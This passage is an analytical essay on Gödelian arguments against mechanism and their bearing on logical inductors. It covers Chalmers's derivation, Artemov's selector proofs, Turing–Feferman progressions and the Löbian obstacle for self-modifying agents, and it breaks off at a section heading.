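McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, considers the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose unassailably believed it, it would be false, and his unassailable beliefs would be unsound. So if those beliefs are sound, the sentence is true and is not one of them. Penrose can follow this reasoning, so if he also unassailably believed that those beliefs were sound, he would come to believe the sentence unassailably, which would make it false.

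Chalmers gives a formal version, which McCullough suggested and which adapts Löb's proof. Let B(A) stand for "I believe A", and let ⊢ A mean that the reasoner can unassailably assert A. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ B(A).
2. ⊢ (B(A) and B(A → C)) → B(C).
3. ⊢ B(A) → B(B(A)).
4. ⊢ ¬B(0 = 1).

The first and third concern introspection, or knowing what one believes. The second is closure under modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and A → C to C. The fourth is belief in one's own consistency. The reasoner also knows enough arithmetic to construct a sentence G for which ⊢ G ↔ ¬B(G). A slightly shortened version of the derivation goes like this:

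1. Suppose the reasoner believes G. It also believes G → ¬B(G), by assumption 1, so it believes ¬B(G), by assumption 2.
2. By assumption 3, it believes B(G) as well.
3. Believing both B(G) and ¬B(G), it believes 0 = 1. The reasoner can follow all this, so ⊢ B(G) → B(0 = 1).
4. By assumption 4, ⊢ ¬B(0 = 1). So ⊢ ¬B(G), and therefore ⊢ G.
5. By assumption 1, ⊢ B(G). Step 3 then gives ⊢ B(0 = 1), which contradicts assumption 4.

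The derivation never assumes that a program could list the reasoner's beliefs, so a non-mechanical mind that satisfied the four assumptions would contradict itself too. Penrose blames the contradiction in his argument on the supposition "I am F". Chalmers rejects this explanation because a very similar contradiction arises without that supposition. He blames assumption 4 instead, arguing that we may be sound but can't know it unassailably.

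McCullough makes the same point about theories. Suppose we add every true sentence of arithmetic to the axioms of ZFC. No program can list the axioms of the resulting theory, but we can define the set of its theorems in the language of set theory. That is enough for Gödel's reasoning to apply, so the theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. McCullough says that if Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including those that no computer could simulate.

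He illustrates the problem with a probe in someone's brain that flashes a "yes" or "no" light to show what the person believes. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes it won't, it flashes, and if they believe it will, the "yes" light flashes instead. Either belief is wrong, and thinking harder doesn't help. Garrabrant and colleagues pose a similar question using a brain scanner, but theirs displays a probability, so the person has more options than "yes" and "no".

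### Restricting what a reasoner asserts

Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if we restrict what it asserts. He imagined one that asserts all the true claims of the form "this computation never halts", and nothing else. It can think privately about other matters, including its own reliability. A sentence equivalent to "I don't assert this sentence" isn't a claim of the permitted form, so the reasoner can't use it to derive a contradiction. No machine could be this reasoner, because it would solve the halting problem.

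The restriction doesn't protect a machine in the same way. If a program lists a machine's assertions, then "the program never lists G" is a claim that a certain search never halts, so it has the permitted form. This is a real difference between Penrose's imaginary reasoner and a machine.

But the restriction also blocks his second argument. Step 4 needs F to prove "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true". Because "I am F" is about what people can prove, this conditional isn't a claim that some computation never halts. Stern (2018), in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, finds the same difficulty with the weaker restriction to sentences of arithmetic. Under that restriction, two moves are invalid: the move from F to F′, and the move from proving the conditional to counting it as something people can prove.

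### Formal versions of the second argument

Without a restriction, Penrose's assumptions are inconsistent. Stern reconstructs the argument using a predicate K(A), meaning that people can in principle prove A. The reconstruction needs the principles that whatever people can prove is true (K(A) → A) and that if we have proved A, we may conclude K(A).

In the 1960s, John Myhill and Richard Montague showed that these principles contradict each other once we add a little arithmetic. Schwarz (2025), in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, explains the problem as a paradox about knowledge, reading K as "I know". Take a sentence G equivalent to ¬K(G). If I know G, then G is true, so I don't know it. This is a contradiction, so I don't know G. But that is equivalent to G, so I have just proved G, and it is hard to see why I still don't know it.

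Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, had already argued that Penrose seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make his premises inconsistent. If the premises are inconsistent on their own, deriving a contradiction from them and "I am F" gives us no evidence about whether I am F.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, looks for a consistent system for assessing the argument. His system, DTK, has predicates for truth and for what people can prove, and both can apply to sentences that contain them. To avoid paradox, DTK treats some sentences, such as the liar, as indeterminate (neither true nor false). Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that a proof of A in DTK yields K(A), the statement that people can prove A, only if DTK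 also proves that A is determinate.

Penrose's argument is invalid in this system. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, that either no machine can match the mind's mathematical output or there are mathematical truths that people can never prove. But Koellner shows that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half, even if we strengthen the principles about what people can prove.

Corradini and Galvan's earlier paper, *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, disputes part of this. Koellner objects that two steps apply the rules for truth and knowledge to indeterminate formulas. Corradini and Galvan reply that we can interpret the formulas as being about arithmetical sentences only. They prove that if a formal system matches the mind on arithmetic, the mind can know something outside arithmetic that the system can't derive. They say this doesn't show that the mind is better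 at mathematics. A machine might prove arithmetical sentences that people can't, although people then couldn't know that the machine was consistent.

Stern also finds gaps in Koellner's reconstruction. To get from the soundness of F to that of F′, we have to assume that anything that follows from truths by modus ponens is true, and that the truth predicate is correct about arithmetic. With these additions, the principles about truth are inconsistent again, and a simple restriction to sentences that don't mention truth doesn't help.

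Stern finds a different argument against mechanism that is valid in KFC, a theory of truth. Let L be the liar sentence. Any F that uses classical logic proves "L or not L". Suppose everything I can prove is true. If I am F, then "L or not L" is true. But in KFC, an "or" sentence is true only if at least one half is true, and neither L nor "not L" can be true. So I am not F. Stern finds this argument unconvincing because it depends on a pathological feature of KFC. It also has little to do with machines, because the same steps would rule out any F that contains classical logic, even if no program could list F's theorems.

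### Belief with closure built in

One can resist Chalmers's derivation by rejecting assumption 2, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Schwarz's version of the derivation doesn't need this assumption. He defines "A follows from my beliefs" to mean that PA, together with some finite list of sentences I believe, proves A. The sentences that follow from my beliefs are then closed under modus ponens by definition, even if my beliefs aren't.

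If a program could list my beliefs, this new predicate would obey the three rules that Löb's proof needs. Schwarz sketches a proof that even if no program could list them, the predicate obeys the rules as long as I believe that I have each belief I have. So if my beliefs are consistent with PA, they don't imply "0 = 1 doesn't follow from my beliefs", so I can't believe that sentence. It seems I can't consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent.

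A commenter on the post found a gap in this last step. Suppose someone's only mathematical belief is 0 = 0, and they also believe, in ordinary language, that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. They needn't have any belief about the long arithmetical sentence that expresses this consistency. The commenter added that people have finitely many arithmetical beliefs. If the sentence describes those beliefs by listing their code numbers, its own code number will normally be larger than any on the list, in which case the sentence can't be one of those beliefs.

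Schwarz conceded the gap but still thought it odd that the consequences of his beliefs can't include the sentence. The second objection wouldn't help a logical inductor, even though Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a positive price each day, because a sentence about the inductor's prices can refer to the program that computes them, which is much shorter than a list of all the prices.

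The same commenter suggested that the paradox about knowledge is really about truth. Let K*(A) mean "A is true, and nobody has written A in giant neon letters on the far side of the moon". Since K*(A) implies A, the earlier reasoning gives a sentence G that is true although K*(G) is false. So somebody must have written G on the moon. This conclusion is absurd, and the argument for it doesn't involve knowledge. Schwarz agreed that it isn't surprising for a predicate that implies truth to lead to paradox. The belief version is more interesting because beliefs can be false.

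Schwarz concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, so we shouldn't base serious philosophical arguments on them. We can be more specific about a logical inductor, because we can define its beliefs in terms of prices and check each assumption.

### The four assumptions under two definitions of belief

The following test is a new analysis. It applies theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues to Chalmers's assumptions, which they don't discuss. It considers an inductor over PA and two definitions of belief:

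| Assumption | Belief as a limiting price of $1 | Belief as a price of at least 99¢ today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If it asserts A, it asserts that it believes A | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Its beliefs are closed under modus ponens | Holds | Fails |
| 3. If it believes A, it believes that it believes A | Holds | Fails near 99¢ |
| 4. It doesn't believe 0 = 1 | Can't assert this | Holds |

Under the first definition, the inductor believes exactly the theorems of PA, so ⊢ A and B(A) both concern provability in PA. Assumptions 1 to 3 are then the three facts behind Löb's theorem. Assumption 4 would require PA to prove its own consistency, so it fails. Chalmers's diagnosis is correct for this kind of belief.

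The result depends on how we describe belief, though. Suppose B(A) is the formula "the price of A converges to $1", and the algorithm includes Garrabrant's extra line, which sets every price to 0 if PA turns out to be inconsistent. This formula is true of the same sentences as before, but PA can't prove this. PA can prove that the price of "0 = 1" doesn't converge to $1, because it converges to 0 whether or not PA is consistent, so assumption 4 now holds. But assumption 1 fails, because PA can't prove that the price of "1 = 1" converges to $1, which would imply that PA is consistent.

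For the second definition, let B(A) mean that the price of A is at least 99 cents today. A logical inductor's guarantees apply to sequences, so let ⊢ A_n mean that the price of A_n on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

Assumption 4 now holds. The price of "0 = 1" converges to 0, so from some day onwards it stays below 99 cents. PA can verify this for each of those days by running the inductor's program. By provability induction, the day-n price of the sentence "the price of '0 = 1' is below 99 cents on day n" therefore approaches $1 as n grows.

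Assumption 1 holds too. If the price of A_n approaches $1, it eventually stays well above 99 cents. The introspection theorem then implies that the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price is at least 99 cents.

### Two errors of one cent

Assumption 2 fails because small doubts add up. If A and A → C each cost 99 cents, C might cost only 98.

For example, the three digits of π that start at position Ack(n, n) have 1,000 possible values, from 000 to 999. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices match frequencies for sequences that look random to the inductor. Suppose that a fraction p of a sequence of decidable sentences is true, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the inductor's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. If the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, each of the 1,000 possibilities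 has a price of about a tenth of a cent.

Let A be "the digits are not between 000 and 008", and let C be "the digits are not between 000 and 017":

- A is false in 9 of the 1,000 cases, so it costs about 99.1 cents.
- A → C is false only if the digits are between 009 and 017. This is another 9 cases, so it also costs about 99.1 cents.
- C is false in all 18 of these cases, so it costs about 98.2 cents.

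The inductor therefore believes A and A → C but doesn't believe C. For every late enough day, PA can prove this because the prices are computable, so by provability induction the inductor becomes nearly certain that its beliefs aren't closed under modus ponens.

### Where the derivation stops

Assumption 3 fails for prices very close to 99 cents, and the sentence G has just such a price. Under the second definition, G_n is equivalent to "the price of G_n on day n is below 99 cents". This is one of the liar sentences from the discussion of paradox resistance, so its price on day n approaches 99 cents. The main sentences in the derivation have these approximate prices on a late day n:

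| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| G_n | 99¢ |
| B(G_n) | 1¢ |
| ¬B(0 = 1) | $1 |
| B(G_n) → B(B(G_n)), from assumption 3 | 99¢ |
| B(G_n) → B(0 = 1), from step 3 | 99¢ |

B(G_n) costs about a cent because it is equivalent to ¬G_n. The last two sentences are "if" statements whose second halves are almost certainly false, so each costs about 99 cents, the price of ¬B(G_n).

Chalmers's derivation needs the reasoner to assert the last sentence in the table. The inductor doesn't assert it, because its price for that sentence never approaches $1, so the argument for ⊢ G lacks a premise it needs. The inductor can keep asserting that it doesn't believe 0 = 1.

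On infinitely many days, the price of G_n is 99 cents or more. The inductor then believes G_n but gives a probability of only about 1% to "I believe G_n". This is a less serious failure of self-knowledge than it sounds, because, as with the earlier liar sentences, the inductor just can't tell which side of the cutoff the price is on.

The introspection theorem guarantees that, on late enough days, if a sentence costs at least 99 cents, the inductor is nearly certain that the sentence costs at least *98* cents. If we replace assumption 3 with this, an inductor that believes G_n also believes that G_n's price is at least 98 cents. It gives a probability of about 99% to that price being below 99 cents. These beliefs are compatible, since the price could be 98.9999 cents. Chalmers's derivation reaches a contradiction only because it uses the same cutoff for both beliefs.

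### Is this a cost?

Penrose would probably object that a 99% probability isn't what he means by unassailable belief. He accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but his argument is about an ideal of proof against which they can correct those mistakes. This is a fair objection to using the second definition to answer his argument directly, but it doesn't show that the definition is a bad account of belief for a reasoner that can make mistakes.

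Giving up closure, the requirement to believe whatever follows from your beliefs, seems right for such a reasoner. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and you have an independent 99.9% chance of being right about each one. The chance that every step is correct is about 37%, but closure would still require you to believe the conclusion. A logical inductor can stay confident in each step and still doubt the conclusion.

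A logical inductor can also still learn from proofs. If the prices of A_n and A_n → C_n both approach $1, then so does the price of C_n, because the sum of the two errors shrinks to zero. Closure under deduction fails only where some doubt remains. The practical drawback is that we can't reason from a list of the sentences the inductor believes without also knowing their prices.

Giving up exact introspection is an even smaller loss, because the cutoff of 99 cents is arbitrary and hardly any decision should depend on whether a price is a tiny amount above or below it.

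The more serious problem is that assumption 4 becomes much weaker. If a reasoner's beliefs are closed under modus ponens, not believing 0 = 1 means that its beliefs are consistent with each other. Without closure, the reasoner could hold beliefs that contradict each other and still not believe 0 = 1.

The digits of π show how large this difference can be. For each of the 1,000 possibilities, the inductor assigns a probability of about 99.9% to "the digits are not these", so it believes all 1,000 sentences. They can't all be true, because one of the possibilities must be correct. In Schwarz's terms, 0 = 1 follows from the inductor's beliefs. His theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the beliefs are consistent with PA.

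For each late enough day, PA can prove that all 1,000 sentences cost at least 99 cents that day and that they contradict each other. By provability induction, the inductor becomes nearly certain that its beliefs, taken together, are inconsistent. It is right, but no efficient trader can exploit this inconsistency, because the inductor's prices for the 1,000 possibilities still add up to about $1.

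## Are there other ways for a machine to endorse its own consistency?

A logical inductor can keep asserting that it doesn't believe 0 = 1 because its beliefs are probabilities, which don't obey the rules behind Löb's theorem. Other researchers have kept to proof or knowledge instead of probabilities and changed something else, such as the arithmetic or how they state consistency.

### Weaker arithmetic

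The second incompleteness theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, so a theory with less might be able to prove its own consistency. Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes such theories, which he has been constructing since 1993. Each has an axiom that in effect states the theory's own consistency.

We can use Gödel's method for self-reference to write the axiom "0 = 1 has no proof from the other axioms and this one". If we add it to PA, the new theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The hard part is finding other axioms weak enough that the theory stays consistent when this one is added.

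Willard's theories treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers. They can express 6 × 7 = 42, but they don't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Multiplication reaches large numbers much faster than addition. If we start with 2 and double it 100 times, the result has 102 binary digits, but if we square it 100 times, the result has more than 10³⁰. Roughly speaking, a theory can carry out Gödel's reasoning about itself only if it can prove that some very large code numbers exist, and Willard's theories can't prove this.

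The theories he discusses there also use a narrower notion of proof, the semantic tableau. To prove A this way, we assume that A is false and split the assumption into cases until every case contains a contradiction. Unlike in an ordinary proof, we can't prove a lemma first and then use it. Every ordinary proof has a tableau version, but the tableau may be so much longer that a weak theory can't prove it exists. So the theory can prove that there is no tableau proof of 0 = 1 without proving that there is no ordinary one.

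This is a real case of a theory endorsing its own consistency. Such theories can prove more claims of the form "all numbers pass this test" than PA does, if we phrase the claims suitably. But according to *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), two of the tableau versions become inconsistent if we add the assumption that every pair of numbers has a product. The theory also assumes its consistency as an axiom instead of proving it from other axioms. Our reason to believe that axiom is Willard's consistency proof, which uses stronger mathematics.

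### Consistency as a list of statements

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) keeps all of PA and argues that it already proves its own consistency. On this view, the sentence Con(PA) is too strong because its "for every number" also covers nonstandard numbers, which never code a real proof. Artemov replaces the sentence with a list, or scheme: "0 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

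PA proves every statement on the list, but a proof of the whole list has to be finite. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines it as a pair:

- a selector, which is a program s that takes n and writes down a PA proof of the nth statement;
- a verifier, which is a single PA proof that s(x) is a correct proof of the xth statement for every x.

Mathematicians already argue this way. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a formula for the coefficients and show that, for any two polynomials, arithmetic proves the resulting equation. For consistency, Artemov's selector uses a definition of truth that covers the formulas in the given proof. The short proofs of bounded consistency that Pudlák describes use the same method.

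Gödel's theorem still holds, because PA can't get from "PA proves every statement on the list" to "every statement on the list is true". For that step, PA would have to prove that everything it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. If the selector used only a fixed, finite set of PA's axioms, PA could take the step, because it can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is reliable. But Artemov's selector needs more and more of the induction axioms as the formulas get more complicated.

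In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) doesn't take a side on whether the list is the right way to express consistency, but one of his results makes the achievement look small. For any claim that all numbers pass some test a computer can run, PA has a selector proof of the claim's instances exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then all numbers pass". When the claim is Con(PA), that statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which PA proves trivially.

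The selector for this trivial case has the same two options as Pudlák's argument that Con(Γ, k) has a proof. If n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector writes out the check that it doesn't, and if n does code one, the selector derives the nth statement from the contradiction. PA can prove that one of these always works.

Artemov calls such a selector "gerrymandered" and excludes it, because a selector must come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. Deciding what counts as genuine takes judgment that no formal rule supplies, but Artemov points out that Gödel's theorem needs such judgment too. For example, PA can prove an artificial consistency statement built by Rosser's method, but logicians don't count this as a proof of consistency.

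That is a fair reply about the trivial selector, but the genuine selector has a similar problem. As Gadsby notes, Artemov's construction works for any suitable theory that can define truth for formulas of limited complexity. One such theory is PA plus ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency. If a selector proof counts as a theory's endorsement of its own consistency, then PA plus ¬Con(PA) also endorses its own consistency.

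A logical inductor's prices show the same gap. "PA proves every statement on the list" is a theorem of PA, so its limiting price is $1, while the limiting price of Con(PA) can still be 1 cent. Artemov says that selector proofs dismantle the Lucas–Penrose argument, but Lucas challenges the machine to produce its Gödel sentence, and a machine limited to PA still can't do that.

### Adding the missing axiom again and again

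If PA can't prove Con(PA), we can add it as an axiom. The new theory can't prove its own consistency, so we add that as well:

T₀ = PA, and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ plus Con(Tₙ).

Alan Turing studied such sequences in his doctoral thesis. As *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before, and Turing continued the sequence into the infinite. Stage ω combines all of the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent, and so on through larger infinite ordinals.

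Each stage proves that the earlier stages are consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. Stage ω comes closest, because any proof in it uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some Tₙ, and Con(Tₙ) is an axiom of the next stage. Stage ω therefore proves that each Tₙ is consistent, but it can't prove that their union, which is stage ω itself, is consistent.

Even so, Turing showed that for any true claim of the form "all numbers pass this test", some version of the sequence proves it. In 1962 Solomon Feferman obtained every true sentence of arithmetic by adding a stronger principle at each stage. Under this principle, for every formula φ and number x, φ(x) is true if the previous theory proves it.

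These results depend on how we describe the theories. For a simplified version of the trick, suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA can't prove it. We write a program that lists the axioms of PA while checking even numbers one by one, and that adds 0 = 1 to the list if it ever finds a counterexample. Let U be the theory whose axioms are the ones the program lists.

1. PA proves that if the conjecture is false, U is inconsistent.
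2. So Con(U) implies the conjecture.
3. If we now add Con(U) to U, the new theory proves the conjecture in one step.

Since the conjecture is true, the program never adds 0 = 1, and U has exactly the same axioms as PA. But we can know this only if we already know that the conjecture is true, so trusting PA isn't enough to justify trusting U.

Turing instead hid the search in the description of an infinite ordinal. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) notes that Feferman's proof also uses non-standard definitions of the axioms, in increasingly intertwined ways. Some single paths through the ordinals reach every true sentence of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that they are far too complicated for any program to follow. Feferman emphasised that this limits what the theorem tells us about knowledge. A machine that followed a simpler path would be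 like the device Lucas considers, which keeps supplying Gödel sentences but still has one of its own.

### Knowing one's code or knowing one's truthfulness

Koellner's system for reasoning about knowledge allows a mind to know that it is some machine, but not to know which. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- I know that there is a program that lists exactly what I know.
- There is a program that I know lists exactly what I know.

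The machine in Carlson's proof, published in 2000, satisfies the first statement and also knows that everything it knows is true. Such a machine can't satisfy the second statement. Suppose it knew that program e lists exactly what it knows. Since it knows that everything it knows is true, it would know that program e never lists 0 = 1. This is a sentence of arithmetic that states the machine's consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem the machine would be inconsistent.

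Carlson's machine avoids this because nothing connects its general statement "whatever I know is true" to a particular program. In its language, "I know that" attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code number. Gödel's method therefore can't produce a sentence equivalent to "I don't know this sentence" unless the machine also has a program and knows that the program's output matches its own knowledge.

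Samuel Alexander constructed a machine with the opposite gap. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) proves that a machine can know its own code if it doesn't also have to know that it is truthful. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. For each number e, take the axioms of PA, some basic principles about knowledge, and the statement "I know φ if and only if program e lists φ" for every φ.
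2. Write a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms. Its code depends on e.
3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to refer to its own code, there is an e for which program e lists exactly these consequences.
4. Let the machine know whatever follows from the axioms for this e. It then knows, correctly, that program e lists what it knows.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) describes a truthful machine that knows its own code "at the cost of its own truth", meaning that the machine doesn't know that everything it knows is true.

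Carlson's machine fully endorses itself but can't identify its own source code. Alexander's machine can identify its source code but, unlike Carlson's, can't endorse the program it identifies. A logical inductor is more like Alexander's machine, because the sentences about its prices refer to its own program. It can also assign a probability to the program's axioms being consistent, but it can't be certain that they are.

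### An agent that has to trust its successor

A practical version of this problem motivated some of the work on logical induction. Suppose an AI system takes an action only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, because the point of building the successor is to find actions that the original can't find.

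To approve the successor, the original has to prove "if T proves that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given b only if it proves that b is safe. So the original can't approve a successor that is just like itself, even though it relies on T for its own decisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. In their paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they looked for "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

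An agent that uses a theory T can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if T proves that theory reliable. Let T₁ be PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and let T₃ add it about T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses PA. The PA agent can't approve another PA agent. This chain is like Feferman's progression in reverse, and it ends even if it starts at an infinite stage, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

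*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent should believe, outside its logic, that its logic is sound. It could then accept proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic. But as someone pointed out in reply to the post, the logic and the belief together make a new system, which asserts the soundness of the old logic but not its own.

A more promising change is to weaken the requirement. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that should accept chocolate when offered it, and should accept another program as its successor only if the chain of successors will keep accepting chocolate. If the program looks for a direct proof of this, Löb's theorem stops it from accepting a copy of itself. Payor instead calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. The program accepts a successor only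 if it finds a proof that the successor is good, so a copy of it meets this definition almost trivially.

Like Artemov's selector proof, this shows that a proof will exist whenever one is needed. It doesn't show that the proofs will be right, so someone outside the chain still has to assume the theory is sound. Payor also calls the method brittle, and his program rejects some successors that seem acceptable, such as one that looks for a proof that a proof exists.

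### Does probability remove the obstacle?

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason with probabilities. This holds for a logical inductor's beliefs. By the self-trust theorem, the inductor roughly defers to its own later prices. The later inductor uses the same theory Γ, so it doesn't have to move to a weaker theory each time.

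A logical inductor can also come to trust a successor that relies on proofs. An inductor over PA learns to believe bounded soundness statements, such as "if PA proves in at most f(n) symbols that the nth action is safe, then that action is safe". This gives the original agent the assurance it wanted about a successor whose proofs stay within such a limit.

But trust at each step doesn't guarantee that a long chain will stay safe. Suppose the nth successor has a 1/n chance of going wrong, starting with n = 2. These chances shrink to zero, but the probability that every successor up to the 100th is safe is only 1%. If the chance instead starts at 1% and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2% forever. A commenter on Payor's post suggests requiring the risks to shrink fast enough to keep their total low. The self-trust theorem doesn't guarantee that, because it establishes that the errors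 shrink to zero but not how quickly.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats probabilistic reflection as only a partial way around the obstacle, and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a different limit, from computability theory, on an agent's ability to verify that a proposed modification is an improvement. Trusting its future beliefs doesn't help the agent verify this.

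There is also a gap between trusting beliefs and trusting actions. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify it. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. Suppose a robot can rewire itself today so that it will turn left tomorrow. Their main argument that it has no reason to do so runs as follows:

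1. Rewiring itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then turning left tomorrow anyway.
2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow.
3. The robot expects its own choice tomorrow to do at least as well as its part in that combination.
4. So it can do at least as well today without rewiring itself.

The robot only has to predict that it will follow the same decision rule tomorrow, not what it will do. But step 3 is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also have to assume that the robot's choices on different days don't interfere with each other.

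Demski and colleagues hope to replace these assumptions with something like logical induction, but logical inductors don't yet meet the needs of an updateless agent. Such an agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also has to consider what it would do in each possible state of belief, but a sentence listing all of an inductor's prices on a given day would be far longer than any sentence the inductor prices that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the length problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would be enough for a more realistic result.

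The follow-up paper *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens step 3. If the robot underestimates its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a modification by at most ε, provided the other assumptions hold exactly. For an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the paper gives conditions under which the average error falls to zero. But the average would still approach zero if the agent badly misjudged a modification on rare occasions, such as days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

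The follow-up also needs either an assumption about how the agent's choices affect each other or a requirement that the agent explore its options. Exploration is a poor way to learn about permanent modifications. Demski and colleagues observe that an agent can't learn how good such a change is, because it never sees all the consequences in any finite time.

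## Does this defeat the claim that no machine can recognise its own soundness?

Lucas and Penrose argued about machines that assert sentences, but a logical inductor only assigns them probabilities. A brief search found nobody who has applied logical induction to either argument. The closest was a 2016 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, which says the result lets us "evade disturbing conclusions such as Godel incompleteness". That goes too far, because an inductor over PA still can't prove that PA is consistent. Most of the authors discussed below weren't writing about logical inductors. The steps connecting their arguments to inductors are new here, as are all the objections except Penrose's.

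### Machines that don't claim to be infallible

Alan Turing answered the Gödelian argument before Lucas made it. In a 1947 lecture, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that several theorems came close to proving this. But he added that they put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that doesn't claim to be infallible.

Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, identifies Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence as the first printed discussion of the argument. Turing accepted that people feel superior when they catch a machine making a mistake, but he didn't think the feeling was very important. The logician Emil Post had already written in 1941 that all we can conclude is that people can't build a machine that does all the thinking they can.

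Krajewski takes two standard replies to Lucas from John Burgess. We might be consistent machines that can't tell they are consistent, or we might be inconsistent machines. A defender of Lucas can complain that these replies contradict each other. Krajewski answers that we must be either consistent or inconsistent, and Lucas is wrong in both cases.

Chalmers doesn't want his reply to Penrose to rely on our being inconsistent. If unsoundness were the only problem with Penrose's argument, he says, no sound system could duplicate some parts of our arithmetical ability. Our ability to recognise Gödel sentences would then depend on our being unsound, which he finds implausible.

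A logical inductor avoids this consequence. It is fallible, since its prices can be badly wrong for any finite length of time, but its axioms can all be true. If it is confident that they are consistent, its confidence doesn't depend on a hidden contradiction. The mechanist can therefore agree with Turing without saying that people are inconsistent.

### Machines that change their answers

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold separately studied trial-and-error machines, which answer a yes-or-no question and may change their answer any finite number of times. Only the last answer counts, but nothing indicates which answer is the last.

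Such a machine can solve problems that an ordinary program can't, such as determining whether any given program halts. It answers "no", runs the program, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. The same method works for every claim of the form "all numbers pass this test", including Con(PA). The machine answers "yes", checks the numbers in turn, and switches to "no" if it finds one that fails.

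Penrose's imaginary reasoner, which asserts every true claim that a particular computation never halts and nothing else, can't be a machine if every assertion has to be final. But a trial-and-error machine, which can retract assertions, ends up with exactly the same ones, so a machine could trust its final answers in the same way.

Trial-and-error machines also weaken Lucas's answer to Rogers, that a machine which adopts and drops unproved sentences is still open to Gödel's construction. Gödel's theorem requires a program that lists the machine's assertions *without ever withdrawing one*. Suppose the machine goes through every sentence of arithmetic in order and keeps each one that seems consistent with PA and the sentences it has already kept. When it discovers a contradiction, it revises its choices:

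1. Its verdict on the first sentence changes at most once. After that, its verdict on the second changes at most once more, and so on, so it eventually settles every sentence.
2. If PA is consistent, the sentences it finally keeps are consistent with PA, and for every sentence they include either the sentence or its negation.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, no program can list such a set. So Lucas can't construct a Gödel sentence for the machine in the usual way.

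The machine still makes mistakes. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the machine does not finally keep D". If the machine keeps D, D is false. If it doesn't, D is true and the machine keeps ¬D, which is false. Its final beliefs are therefore consistent but unsound. Whether they include Con(PA) also depends on the order of the list. The machine keeps Con(PA) if it reaches that sentence early enough, but keeps ¬Con(PA) if it reaches that one first.

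A logical inductor's limiting prices are similar, because a program approaches them without ever showing how close it is. Unlike this machine, the inductor can give an undecidable sentence a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

### Why people trust Peano arithmetic

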